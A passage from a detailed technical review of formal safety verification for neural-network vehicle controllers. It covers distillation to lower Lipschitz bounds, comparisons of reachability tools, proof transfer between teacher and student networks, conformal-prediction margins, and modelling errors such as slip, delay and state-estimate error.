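| Verisig | Distilled | 150.4 | Unknown | 14 | 12 s |
| Verisig | Distilled | 17.1 | Unknown | 18 | 12 s |

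With the original network, ReachNN's computed set touched the avoid set at step 15. With the first student, the set grew more slowly but touched a wall at step 34, before reaching the target. With the second student, the set was entirely inside the target at step 40 and had not touched any obstacle. ReachNN took about 52 minutes per control step for the original network, 7 for the first student and 2 for the second. The total times understate this difference because the failed runs stopped early.

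For ReachNN's failed runs, the last step in the table is when the computed set first overlapped an obstacle, not when a car would crash. That step depends on how loose the set is and how much room the corridor leaves at that point.

Verisig replaces each neuron with differential equations and analyses the network and the car together as one system. Its reachable sets still looked narrow when it stopped, but Fan and colleagues found that the error term was about to explode in the next control step. Distillation increased the number of steps Verisig could compute from 6 to 18, but a proof needs 40. The last tanh student had a bound of 17.1, not much above the 13.1 that was low enough for ReachNN, so a low bound doesn't guarantee a proof with every tool.

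### How much does the Lipschitz bound explain?

The tests on the small system with two state variables, described in the previous section, followed the same pattern. Its equations are:

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = u x₂² − x₁

ReachNN proved the requirement only for the network with the lowest bound. Verisig returned *unknown* for all three of its networks, but it got further when the bound was lower, reaching step 5 with a bound of 400, step 14 with a bound of 100 and step 22 with a bound of 11.3.

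Including the corridor, there are four series of three networks, and in every series the tool did better as the bound fell. If the bound made no difference, one series would come out in that order one time in six, and all four would about once in 1,300. This is fairly strong evidence that the bound, or something that changes along with it, affects how well ReachNN and Verisig perform. It doesn't show which, because networks with different bounds also steer differently.

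Sherlock's computed sets barely changed with the Lipschitz bound. Like ReachNN, Sherlock replaces the network with a polynomial, but it finds the error by solving an optimisation problem over the network's ReLU pieces, so its error limit doesn't depend on that bound. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the other tools' sets grow mainly because of how the tools build them, not because of the controllers.

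The comparison is less direct than it looks, though. Each tool was tested on a different type of network, and Sherlock's networks had bounds of at most 93.6, while the other two tools were also tested on networks with bounds of 390 and 400. ReachNN can handle Sherlock's ReLU networks, so running both tools on the same three would have been a more direct test.

### Faster proofs with ReachNN*

Fan and colleagues report five more before-and-after pairs in their paper on ReachNN*, the faster successor to ReachNN. The main example adds an obstacle to the two-variable system. The others come from numbered benchmarks, the first of which is the same system without the obstacle. The published times leave out distillation, so the last column below adds the average distillation time of 245 seconds.

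| Problem | Network | Original | Distilled | Distilled, with distillation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, with obstacle | ReLU and tanh | Unknown, 12,718 s | Verified, 103 s | 348 s |
| Benchmark 1 | tanh | Unknown, 76 s | Verified, 70 s | 315 s |
| Benchmark 2 | tanh | Unknown, 71 s | Verified, 69 s | 314 s |
| Benchmark 6 | ReLU | Verified, 1,126 s | Verified, 12 s | 257 s |
| Benchmark 6 | ReLU and tanh | Verified, 1,410 s | Verified, 674 s | 919 s |

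The paper reports that verification became 123 times faster on the main example. With distillation time included, the speedup is about 37 times. Both figures compare a successful run with one that took three and a half hours and was inconclusive. The two pairs of runs for benchmark 6 are better evidence about speed, because both runs in each pair ended in a proof. With distillation time included, verification became 4.4 times faster in one pair and 1.5 times faster in the other.

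Leaving out the distillation time is reasonable if the engineers distil once and verify many times. For a start region cut into 500 boxes, the 245 seconds of distillation add about half a second per box. But if the first student fails verification or drives badly, they have to distil again.

The main example also used a tolerance of 0.4, eight times the corridor's. If the tolerance applies to the average squared error, the typical difference between teacher and student can be as large as 0.63, compared with 0.22 in the corridor. A looser tolerance lets the two networks differ more, which makes it less accurate to treat the two runs as tests of the same controller.

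### What does each pair of verdicts show?

Each verdict applies only to the closed loop that the tool analysed. With three possible verdicts for each network, there are nine combinations:

| Original | Distilled | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Verified | Both meet the requirement. Distillation may still have saved time. |
| Verified | Unknown | The original meets the requirement. The student is harder for this tool to verify. |
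| Verified | Falsified | Distillation broke a working controller. |
| Unknown | Verified | The student meets the requirement. The original may or may not. |
| Unknown | Unknown | Neither question is settled. |
| Unknown | Falsified | The student fails. The original may or may not. |
| Falsified | Verified | Distillation removed a real failure. |
| Falsified | Unknown | The original fails. The student may or may not. |
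| Falsified | Falsified | Both fail, perhaps from different starting states. |

The results prove that the student meets a requirement that the original fails only if the original is *falsified* and the student is *verified*. In the corridor pair, the original is *unknown* and the student is *verified*, which is easy to mistake for such a proof. When Fan and colleagues simulated the corridor networks from random starting states, the runs suggested that all three ReLU controllers might meet the requirement.

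They don't give the number of runs, which limits what the simulations can show. If n random runs all succeed, the share of failing starts is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred successful runs would still allow 3% of starts to fail, and 10,000 would allow 0.03%.

The combination of results can also change with the tool. In the competition results from Sasaki and colleagues, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified both the standard and the robust controller of the navigation robot, while JuliaReach verified the robust controller but returned *unknown* for the standard one. Similarly, in tests by Wendl and colleagues, only two of the four tools verified the standard controller.

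### What later tools found

Benchmark 1 allows a direct check of an *unknown* verdict because other tools have since analysed its tanh controller without distilling it. In *POLAR*, Huang and colleagues ran ReachNN* on it again and got *unknown* again. On the same machine, POLAR proved the requirement in 25 seconds and Verisig 2.0 in 70.

*POLAR-Express* (2023) extended the comparison to seven tools, and five of them verified the original controller. RINO and the new version of POLAR each took under two seconds, CORA took 3 seconds, JuliaReach 17 seconds and Verisig 2.0 about a minute. NNV returned *unknown*, as did a combination of alpha-beta-CROWN and Flow*. So the original controller had met its requirement, and the first *unknown* was due to the limits of ReachNN*.

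The other benchmarks are less reliable for this purpose because the published tables disagree. For benchmark 6, the ReachNN* paper lists the sigmoid and tanh controllers as *falsified*, while *POLAR* lists both as *verified*, including in its results for ReachNN*. The same loop can't both meet and violate a requirement, so either the networks or the sets changed between the two papers, or one table contains an error. For benchmark 1, the two papers give the same ReachNN* verdicts for all four controllers.

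As far as the published results show, no one has run such a check on the original network for the corridor problem. It is missing from the test suites in *POLAR* and *POLAR-Express* and from the 12 problems in the 2026 competition, although Fan and colleagues posted the problem and its networks online.

A rerun would probably take little computing time. The competition's unicycle moves by nearly the same equations and runs for 50 control steps, and CORA verified it in 8 seconds. The corridor's initial set is twice as wide as the unicycle's in each coordinate and ten times as wide in heading, so splitting it into boxes of the unicycle's size would give 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 boxes. At 8 seconds each, they would take a little over five minutes. The original network's steering may be harder to enclose than the unicycle's, so the real time could be much longer.

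If a current tool verified the original network, distillation would have been a workaround for the earlier tool's imprecision. If it instead found an initial state from which the original network fails, the simulations would have missed a real fault, and the distilled network would count as a repair.

### Does the student drive better?

The verified student passed closer to the square obstacle than the other networks did. Fan and colleagues don't report the distances, but a hypothetical example shows how the tool can verify only the controller that passes closer. Suppose the original's real runs stay at least 0.6 units from the obstacle, and the tool's reachable set extends 0.8 units beyond them. The set overlaps the obstacle by 0.2 units, so the verdict is *unknown*. If the student's runs come within 0.3 units of the obstacle but its set extends only 0.1 units beyond them, the tool proves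 a clearance of 0.2 units.

If a gust that isn't in the plant model pushed either car 0.4 units towards the obstacle, the original would still miss it and the student would hit it. But the student's margin of 0.2 units is proved for every start in the initial set, while the original's 0.6 was observed only in the simulated starts. We therefore can't tell from the verdicts alone which car is safer on a real road.

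Passing closer to the obstacle should have made the requirement harder to prove, so the proof must have succeeded because the student's computed set was tighter.

A student network does not necessarily perform worse than its teacher. *Cocktail* (2021) describes a later distillation method that combines several expert controllers into one teacher, then trains a student with a lower Lipschitz constant. In its experiments, the student used control energy more efficiently than the teacher.

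The ranking can also depend on the size of the measurement errors. Wendl and colleagues trained one version of their quadrotor controller with a penalty only on the spread of its own commands. That version had the best guaranteed reward when the errors were large, but a worse one when they were small.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

A fair comparison requires the same plant model, control step, initial set, target, avoid set, horizon and tool version for both networks. Both also need the same total time, including distillation. If the distilled network takes 245 seconds to train, the original should get 245 extra seconds for splitting.

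Identical tool settings can still favour one network. *POLAR-Express* addresses a similar problem in comparing tools by tuning each tool for each benchmark until the computed sets are about equally tight, before comparing run times. Where a tool can't solve a benchmark, the paper reports the result from the best settings found. It also records crashes separately from *unknown* results, because a crash such as a division by zero gives no information about the controller. The same approach would work for comparing two networks, as long as both get the same amount of tuning.

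The next step is to compare the computed sets at equal control steps, which shows much more than comparing the verdicts. A set's width is the spread of the real runs plus the slack that the tool adds. Suppose that at step 15 the original's simulated runs spread over 0.3 units and its computed set is 1.5 wide, while the student's runs spread over 0.4 and its set is 0.6 wide. The slack has fallen from 1.2 to 0.2 even though the student's cars are slightly more scattered, so distillation has let the tool compute a tighter set without bringing the cars closer together.

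Simulation misses some extreme runs, so it makes the slack look larger than it is. An inner approximation, a computed set guaranteed to lie inside the true reachable set, gives a lower bound on the real spread.

Wendl and colleagues similarly bound a controller's worst-case reward. Verification gives the lower bound, a reward the controller is certain to achieve, and simulated attacks give the upper bound, a reward it sometimes fails to exceed. If the ranges for two controllers don't overlap, the controller with the higher range has the better worst case.

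Simulations can also check the tool itself with little computation, because every simulated run should stay inside the computed set. In *POLAR-Express*, the sets from the version of CORA then available failed this check on a quadrotor with 12 state variables, so a *verified* verdict based on them would be worthless.

The comparison of driving behavior should report the car's smallest distance to any obstacle, both in simulation and in the computed reachable sets, along with its arrival time and how sharply it steers. These figures would show whether making the network easier to verify also made the car pass closer to obstacles.

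Finally, one original and one student at each target bound are too few, because training the same network twice from different random starting weights can give different controllers. Wendl and colleagues used five random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals. A distillation study could train ten originals, distil each one and count how many pairs fall into each row of the verdict table. If eight pairs went from *unknown* to *verified* and the other two didn't change, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because with no real effect all eight changes would go in that direction only once in 256 times.

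Each original network should also have a second student that is trained only to imitate it, not to lower the Lipschitz bound. If these students passed verification as often as the low-bound ones, the improvement would come from retraining and not from the lower bound. The corridor student with a bound of 100 is a partial control, since it had the same teacher and tolerance as the verified one and its result was still *unknown*.

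## When does a proof for the distilled network also cover the original?

A proof for the distilled network covers the original only if engineers can also bound how much the two controllers differ. They need this bound only if the original drives the vehicle. Fan and colleagues intend the distilled network to drive the corridor car, so their proof doesn't need to cover the original.

Companies that distil driving models also put the student in the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the driverless-taxi company's teacher models are too big to make decisions on board in real time, so it distils them into smaller students. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate onboard system checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. NVIDIA's *What are the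 best tools for using a large reasoning AV model* (2026) says that Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, serves as a teacher in data centres, and the models distilled from it run in the vehicle.

These companies distil a model to fit it into the car's computer, not to make it verifiable. A student that drives from camera images is still far too large for reach-avoid tools. To use these tools, engineers would have to distil the student again into a tiny network that exists only for the proof. The onboard student would then be the original that the proof has to cover. The same problem arises if the original is a supplier's controller that the vehicle's maker can't replace.

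### Rerunning the proof with a margin on the commands

Write f for the original network and g for the student. Suppose engineers can prove that their commands never differ by more than ε at the same state:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every state x in a region D

They can then repeat the student's proof with an added disturbance. At each reading, the tool models the command as g(x) + e, where e can be any number from −ε to ε, and tracks every trajectory the car could take as a result.

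When the original network drives a car from a state in the initial set, its first command is within ε of the student's command at that state, so the tool allowed for it. The car therefore stays inside the computed flowpipe until the next reading. At that reading the car is again in the computed set, so the same argument applies. If the disturbed sets reach the target and miss every obstacle, so does every car that the original drives from the initial set.

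The argument doesn't depend on the path of the car driven by the student network, so it doesn't matter if the two cars drift apart. But the limit ε must hold wherever the car driven by the original network could be, so D must contain the new, wider sets, not just those from the first proof. Engineers can choose a large D, rerun the proof and check that the sets at the readings stay inside it. Some tools can already include the disturbance. The problem definition that Akinwande and colleagues use includes a set of permitted perturbations to the state, and a command error could be included there once it is converted into a state error.

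ε probably has to be a few hundredths at most. If the corridor car steers too hard by ε in the same direction throughout, and nothing corrects it, it ends up about ½εT² to one side after T time units. With T = 6.6, the shortest possible drive, an ε of 0.01 gives 0.22 units and an ε of 0.05 gives 1.1, while the target is only 0.75 wide. The student's own steering would correct part of the error, so the real limit may be higher than in this uncorrected case.

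The corridor's student may not be that close to its teacher. Its training tolerance may have allowed a typical steering difference of 0.22, as calculated earlier, and the largest difference would be at least that big.

A distilled network with a low Lipschitz bound also can't closely match sharp changes in the original network's commands, which puts a lower limit on ε. If the original changes its command by 1.5 over a distance of 0.05, the distilled network's bound of 13.1 means ε must be at least 0.42. Smoothing out such a change during distillation makes the distilled network easier to verify, but it also makes the proof harder to apply to the original.

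### Proving how far two networks differ

The usual way to find ε is to join the two networks into one. Xiang and Shao (2022) developed this method in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* and used it to speed up the verification of the ACAS Xu networks. The joined network sends one input through both networks side by side, and a last layer subtracts one output from the other to give exactly f(x) − g(x). If one network has fewer layers, extra layers that pass their values on unchanged bring it to the same depth. An ordinary tool for analysing networks can then bound the joined network's output.

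In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Shao (2023) applied this to a closed loop and called it guaranteed model reduction. They replaced a cruise-control network that had five hidden layers of 20 neurons with one that had two layers of five. The two networks' acceleration commands differed by at most ρ = 1.0234, about half the size of the braking command given to the car in front. Computing the reachable sets over 300 control steps took 12.4 seconds with the original network and 1.1 seconds with the small network plus a margin for the difference.

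This saves time because the joined network, though larger than the original, is analysed only once, before the run, whereas a closed-loop proof has to enclose the controller's output at every control step. If the original is too large to analyse even once, the method doesn't help.

The published algorithm wrongly widens the small network's commands by ρ/2 at each step, when the definition of ρ requires the full ρ. Suppose the original always outputs 1 and the small network always outputs 0. Then ρ is 1, and a margin of ρ/2 gives commands from −0.5 to 0.5, which leaves out the original's command. In the cruise-control test, the widened sets still enclosed those computed for the original, so the error did no visible harm. Verification would probably also succeed with the full margin, because the cars start at least 83 metres apart and the safe distance is about 52 metres. But the guarantee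 holds only if a rerun with the full ρ confirms this.

Further training can reduce the largest difference between the student and its teacher. Chen, Mo and colleagues, in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, look for inputs where the two networks differ most, correct the training data there and distil again. On a randomly generated teacher with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, this cut the proved maximum difference from 0.107 to 0.069. This is only one small example, but the method targets the largest difference, which a transferred proof must bound, rather than an average error.

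*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) also trains on the largest error, but it carries a guarantee in the opposite direction, from teacher to student. The teacher is a predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every control step, and the student is a network that replaces it. With a proved error of about 0.0009, the closed loop is guaranteed to settle in a small region around its goal. All 60 simulated runs entered that region within nine steps.

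*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) defines when a smaller network is exactly equivalent to a larger one. When the two are equivalent, a proof for the smaller network also covers the larger one, with ε = 0. Requiring exact equivalence limits how much the network can shrink, so the paper also defines an approximate version that bounds the deviation.

Equivalence checking means trying to prove that two finished networks behave alike. Bounding each network's outputs separately works badly. If two identical networks both have outputs between −1 and 1, their separate ranges allow a difference of 2, although the true difference is zero. Differential verification instead bounds the difference directly, layer by layer. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) improve this method for networks that have been pruned (had some connections removed)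 and retrained, and examine which kinds of equivalence benefit from it. A pruned network can keep many of the original's weights, so the difference may stay small from layer to layer. The corridor's student has the same layout as its teacher but started from new weights, so it would probably gain less.

### The cost of finding ε by sampling

Sampling can also give a proved limit, by the same reasoning as ReachNN's error bound. In the worst case, the original's command rises while the student's falls, so the difference between the corridor networks has a Lipschitz bound of 244.3 + 13.1 = 257.4. If the engineers divide the region into cubes and compare the networks at the centre of each cube, then

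ε ≤ (largest difference at any centre) + 257.4 × (half a cube's diagonal)

To bring the second term down to 0.01, the cubes must be about 0.000045 wide. Covering the initial set alone then takes 11 billion points, or 11 seconds at a billion points per second. But the limit has to hold for the whole drive, and covering a box from the start to the target (6.75 by 3.6 units, with 2 radians of heading) takes about 540 trillion points, or six days at the same rate.

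Six days is acceptable for a network that rarely changes, and the cars visit only part of that box. But each additional state variable multiplies the number of points by tens of thousands. The second term also uses up 0.01 of a very small allowance, even if the networks agree at every centre.

A tool that analyses the networks directly doesn't need the sum of the two Lipschitz bounds. One such tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, can bound many pieces of the input region in parallel on graphics processors, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Applied to the joined network, it could use large pieces where the difference changes slowly and small ones only where it changes quickly.

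### Adding a margin to the finished proof

Engineers could keep the student's reachable sets, without rerunning the proof, and calculate how far the original's car can be from the student's. If that distance is less than the student's clearance from every obstacle, the original avoids the obstacles too. To show that the original also reaches the target, the student's final set must lie inside the target by at least the same distance. The corridor car's target is 0.75 wide, so if the distance were 0.375, the student's cars would all have to arrive exactly midway across it.

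Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, developed this approach for networks that engineers retrain as new data arrives. The aim is to transfer the safety proof of one version to the next. A limit on the difference at the same state is no longer enough, because after the first control step the two cars are in different places and the networks receive different inputs. Habeeb and colleagues therefore call two controllers (L, ε)-conformant if

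‖f(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ + ε for all states x and x′

The first term allows for the different inputs and the second for the different networks. This inequality holds if the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε whenever both receive the same state, with L equal to either network's Lipschitz bound. The difference between f(x) and g(x′) is at most the difference between f(x) and g(x), which is at most ε, plus the difference between g(x) and g(x′), which is at most the student's Lipschitz bound times the distance between x and x′.

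The plant must be linear and move in discrete steps, where A and B are fixed matrices:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

Let Δₖ be the distance between the two cars after k steps from the same start, so Δ₀ = 0. In one step, the old distance grows by at most a factor ‖A‖, and the difference in commands adds at most ‖B‖ times its size:

Δₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖A‖ Δₖ + ‖B‖ (L Δₖ + ε) = h Δₖ + ‖B‖ ε,  where h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖ L

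Applying this k times gives a geometric series:

Δₖ ≤ ‖B‖ ε (1 + h + h² + … + hᵏ⁻¹) = ‖B‖ ε (1 − hᵏ) / (1 − h)

If h is exactly 1, the sum is k‖B‖ε. Everything depends on whether h is above or below 1. These are the results for ‖B‖ = 0.4, L = 1 and ε = 0.1:

| ‖A‖ | h | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 294 |

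In the first row, the bound never exceeds 0.4 however long the run. In the last, it is useless long before step 40.

Vehicles fall in the last row. Without a command, a car stays where it is or keeps rolling, so its position carries over in full to the next step and ‖A‖ is at least 1. Any positive L then makes h greater than 1. The theorem doesn't apply to the corridor car, whose equations are nonlinear, but the same reasoning indicates the scale of the problem. With the student's Lipschitz bound of 13.1 and a control step of about a sixth of a time unit, h is above 3, so h⁴⁰ is more than 10¹⁹.

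### What the experiments found

To check conformance, Habeeb and colleagues build a joined network that takes two states instead of one and outputs the distance between the states and the difference between the commands. The tool nnenum then searches for a pair of states that breaks the inequality. They tested this on five rocket-landing networks with two to six hidden layers of up to 500 neurons. Finding such a pair usually took seconds. Proving that none exists took longer, and the time grew with the size of the networks. For eight pairs of smaller aircraft collision-avoidance networks, every check finished within a second.

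In simulated runs, the differences were always smaller than the bound, and the gap was widest when h was above 1. The bound grows quickly. For the rocket, ‖A‖ is 1.001 and ‖B‖ is 0.1, so with L = 1 and ε = 2 the bound is 3.2 after ten steps of a thousandth of a second each. After 100 steps, or a tenth of a second of flight, it is about 30,000, for a rocket that starts at a height of 60 with a speed of 40.

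For a second version of the rocket, with ‖A‖ = 0.801, the bound is 1.3 after ten steps and never exceeds about 2. But this version is unrealistic, because the rocket's height and speed both shrink by a fifth every millisecond. The experiments show that conformance checking works on networks of useful size, but not yet that it can transfer a safety proof from one vehicle controller to another. Habeeb and colleagues call tighter bounds crucial for that step.

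### Why the bound ignores good steering

The bound is loose because it adds ‖A‖ and ‖B‖L as if every correction pushed the two cars further apart. In the earlier example, the distilled network halves the car's distance from the centre line at every step. Suppose the original network does the same, with an error of up to 0.05 metres at each step. Then ‖A‖ = 1, ‖B‖ = 1 and L = 0.5, so h = 1.5, and after 40 steps the bound on the distance between the two cars is about 1,100 kilometres. In fact, each step halves that distance and adds at most 0.05 metres, so the cars are never more than 0.1 metres apart.

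*Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) uses this effect for linear systems. It treats the plant and a stabilising controller as one system, so the corrections count in the right direction, and measures the deviation with a weighted squared distance Ω. If the command error never exceeds a fixed limit, then

Ωₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − γ) Ωₜ + c

where γ is a fraction between 0 and ½, and c grows with the square of the command error. Every step removes a fixed share of the old deviation and adds at most a fixed amount, so the total stays below c/γ for all time. A rerun of the student's proof can benefit in the same way, because a tool that keeps a formula for the command also takes account of the corrections.

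In control theory, approximate bisimulation guarantees that two systems stay close. It pairs their states so that paired states are within ε of each other and remain paired after every step. The gap between the two runs therefore never exceeds ε. Habeeb and colleagues consider this condition too strong for neural networks, because it would require outputs within ε of each other whenever the inputs are within ε.

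The term "approximate bisimulation" can mislead, because Xiang and Shao, and Chen and colleagues, use it for something weaker. They define the "approximate bisimulation error" as the largest difference between two networks' outputs for the same input. Two controllers with an error of 0.07 can send their cars metres apart. This error can serve as the ε when the verification is rerun, but not as a margin around a finished proof.

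### Estimating the difference from random runs

Neither method works for a controller that steers from camera images, because it has thousands of inputs and no one can write down exactly which image the camera would produce in each state. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, therefore use statistics to estimate the difference between the original and distilled networks. Their original networks take a 64 × 64 pixel image and a velocity as input. They use the distillation method from the corridor test to train small students that take the state directly, and verify the students with POLAR. They then widen the results to allow for the estimated difference.

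The margin comes from conformal prediction, a way of turning a sample into a bound without assumptions about the shape of the errors. For a pendulum that the controller must swing upright, Geng and colleagues divide the starting states into 64 squares. In each square they choose 60 random starts, run both controllers from each one, and record the largest distance between the two runs. They sort the 60 distances and take the one with rank

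r = ⌈(60 + 1) × (1 − α)⌉ = ⌈61 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈57.95⌉ = 58

where α = 0.05 is the permitted chance of failure and the brackets mean rounding up. The 58th smallest distance is the margin.

This works because the distance for one more random start is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 58th smallest of the other 60 distances is therefore at least 58/61, or 95.1%. The new start must be drawn from the same distribution as the other 60, independently of them. With fewer than 19 runs, the required rank would exceed the number of runs, so there would be no finite margin at this level.

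Geng and colleagues use the sample in two ways. Trajectory inflation widens each of the student's reachable sets by the margin, like the approach of Habeeb and colleagues but with a measured distance. Action inflation records differences between commands instead of distances between runs, and reruns the student's proof with that margin on the commands. (Their definition compares commands from each controller's own run, whereas their program listing compares both controllers at the states of the original's run. The listing matches the argument for a rerun given above.)

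They tested both on the pendulum, on an underpowered car that must climb a hill, and on a cart that balances a pole. In each test the system had to be in a target region after a set number of steps, between 20 and 60, with no obstacles. To judge the results, they divided the starting states into thousands of small cells, simulated ten runs from each and counted a cell as safe if all ten succeeded. The table gives the share of these safe cells that each method verified:

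| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction alone | 66% | 47% | 67% |
| Trajectory inflation, one student | 47% | 72% | 72% |
| Trajectory inflation, several students | 79% | 72% | 75% |
| Action inflation, one student | 6% | 11% | 66% |
| Action inflation, several students | 41% | 27% | 72% |

Trajectory inflation did better in every test. It measures how far apart the two controllers' runs actually get, after both have corrected their errors, while action inflation allows for the worst error at every step. Training several students, each for a different part of the starting states, helped action inflation most, because a single student differed too much from the original in some places. Verification took about six hours for each test.

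The results depend on how well the images match the states. When Geng and colleagues added random noise to the pendulum's state before generating each image, the share verified by trajectory inflation with several students fell from 79% to 67% with mild noise and to 53% with stronger noise. Almost none of the verified cells were unsafe at either noise level.

### Does a bound for one random start cover a whole region?

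Geng and colleagues claim more than the sample supports. In their first theorem, they state that the widened sets contain the original network's whole reachable tube, meaning every run from every start in the region, with at least 95% probability. But conformal prediction gives a bound for one new random start, and in the proof they apply it to all starts at once.

A counterexample shows that this step fails. Suppose the original follows the student exactly from 99% of the starts in a square and drives off in another direction from the remaining 1%. The 58th smallest distance, and so the margin, is zero unless at least three of the 60 random starts fall in that 1%, which happens only about 2% of the time. When the margin is zero, the widened tube misses the stray runs unless the student's computed sets happen to be loose enough to contain them. The bound for a single random start is still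 correct, since 99% of starts behave as predicted.

Even that bound is an average over many possible samples. For any one set of 60 runs, the margin has about a 42% chance of covering less than 95% of the starts in the square, and about a 5% chance of covering less than 90%. More runs would narrow this spread.

The next problem is the number of regions. The later theorems keep the figure of 95% for all the regions together, without any correction. If someone picks one random start in each of the pendulum's 64 squares, and the squares are independent, the chance that all 64 runs stay within their margins can be as low as

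0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.038

or about 4%. For the 625 regions of the cart and pole, it can be practically zero. The error in the proof is easy to find. It takes the union of the events for the separate regions, which requires the margin to hold in at least one region, but the theorem needs it to hold in all of them.

In the mountain-car test, 97.9% of the cells that trajectory inflation verified with several student networks were safe. Roughly a hundred verified cells contained a starting state from which the simulated car missed its target, so the verified set as a whole was not safe. Geng and colleagues count the result as a success because 97.9% exceeds the required 95%. That comparison is reasonable for individual cells, but their third theorem states that the whole verified set is safe with a probability of at least 95%.

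A standard correction divides the permitted chance of failure among the regions. With 64 squares, each may fail with a probability of 0.05/64, or about 0.0008, so the ranking formula requires at least 1,279 runs per square. That is about 82,000 runs in total, compared with the 3,840 that Geng and colleagues used. With 95% probability, the corrected margins would hold simultaneously for one random start in each square, but they still would not cover every start. That would require a proven limit on the difference between the two controllers, which Geng and colleagues suggest conformance analysis might one day provide.

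## How well does the verified model match the real vehicle?

Even a proof for the right controller applies only to the plant model and to the inputs that the model feeds to the network. A real vehicle has tyres that slip, brakes that respond late and sensors that misread. A verification tool can allow for these differences if engineers can put limits on them. The usual way is to add a disturbance w to the equations of motion:

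ẋ = f(x, u, w), where w can take any value in a set W at any moment

The proof then covers the real vehicle as long as some w in W accounts for everything the vehicle does. A larger W covers more real behaviour but also widens the reachable sets, so if W is too large, the verifier can return *unknown* instead of *verified*.

### Tyres and brakes

The corridor car always moves in the direction it points, whereas a real car's tyres let it slide slightly sideways. Suppose the real car's direction of travel can differ from its heading by up to 0.02 radians, or about 1 degree. Over the shortest possible drive of 6.6 units, the car can drift 0.13 units to one side if the steering doesn't correct it. That is tolerable for a target 0.75 units wide. On a slippery surface where the difference can reach 0.1 radians, the drift grows to 0.66 units.

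Modeling an uncertain property as a disturbance that can change at any moment is often too pessimistic, because a worn brake stays worn for the whole drive. Engineers can instead treat the property as a constant state variable with a range in the initial set. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that brakes behind a stopped vehicle. Its initial set has ranges for distance, speed, how strongly the brakes respond, and how much the car slows without them. The last two add two dimensions, so halving every range produces 16 boxes instead of four.

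Friction is hard to describe with a single number. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) measured a car brake on a test bench in eight conditions, including a wet disc and a corroded one. Their equations fitted each condition well when each had its own values for the six parameters. When they fitted one set of parameters to six conditions together, the mean squared error in brake pressure was at least seven times larger than for any condition fitted alone. They therefore kept a single model and added disturbances wide enough to cover all six conditions.

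### Delay and timing

The hydraulic unit in that brake takes 0.14 seconds to respond, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 3.9 metres. A proof can include a fixed delay exactly if the model stores the values that have not yet taken effect. With a time step of 0.015 seconds, the brake model stores nine successive pressures, so it has ten state variables instead of two.

A varying delay is harder to handle than a fixed one. If a steering command can take effect anywhere between 0.02 and 0.05 seconds after a reading, the tool has to allow for both the old and the new command during that interval.

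The control step in the proof must also match the one on the vehicle. Controllers that act more often usually perform better. However, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that current methods can prove safety only for a smaller region as the control frequency rises, because errors build up over more steps. Earlier work on their example, a taxiing aircraft, assumed one command per second. This trade-off could lead a team to verify a slow controller and install a fast one, but the proof would not cover the fast one.

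### Errors in the estimated state

Localisation error enlarges the initial set and also affects every later reading. The network steers by the estimated state, while the car moves from its true state. At each reading, the tool must therefore enclose the commands for every estimate within the permitted error.

For the corridor networks, if the state estimate is off by 0.01 units, the distilled network's Lipschitz bound of 13.1 limits the change in its command to at most 0.13. The original network's bound of 244.3 allows a change of up to 2.4, which is more than the whole steering range. Distillation therefore also makes state error easier to include in the verification, at least for tools that rely on this bound.

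Lin and colleagues include the error in a Hamilton-Jacobi value map. At each grid point, they use alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the network's command over all possible estimates, then compute the map using the worst command within those bounds. For their rover, the bounds took about 30 minutes to compute on a grid of 100 million points, and the map took another 20 seconds.

The map can also help engineers choose a controller. The taxiing aircraft failed under the wider error limits mentioned earlier, but other steering settings kept it safe under them. One of the unsafe alternatives reacted so strongly to sideways position that it drove the aircraft off the runway when the camera-based estimate of that position was wrong.

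### Other road users

The proof represents other vehicles as avoid sets that change with time. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) verifies a simplified car in a traffic scenario with six other vehicles. It describes the space each one occupies during each tenth of a second, which gives 170 avoid sets.

Checking so many sets is manageable, but deciding where the other vehicles might go is harder. If a car ahead can brake or accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared, its position is uncertain by 4 metres either way after one second and 36 metres after three. If the avoid sets cover this whole range, they soon fill the road, and no controller can get past them. Engineers can shrink the sets by assuming that drivers keep to their lanes and don't brake without reason, but then the proof doesn't apply when a driver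 breaks either assumption. The sets must also cover how other drivers react to the verified vehicle itself.

### The network that runs on board

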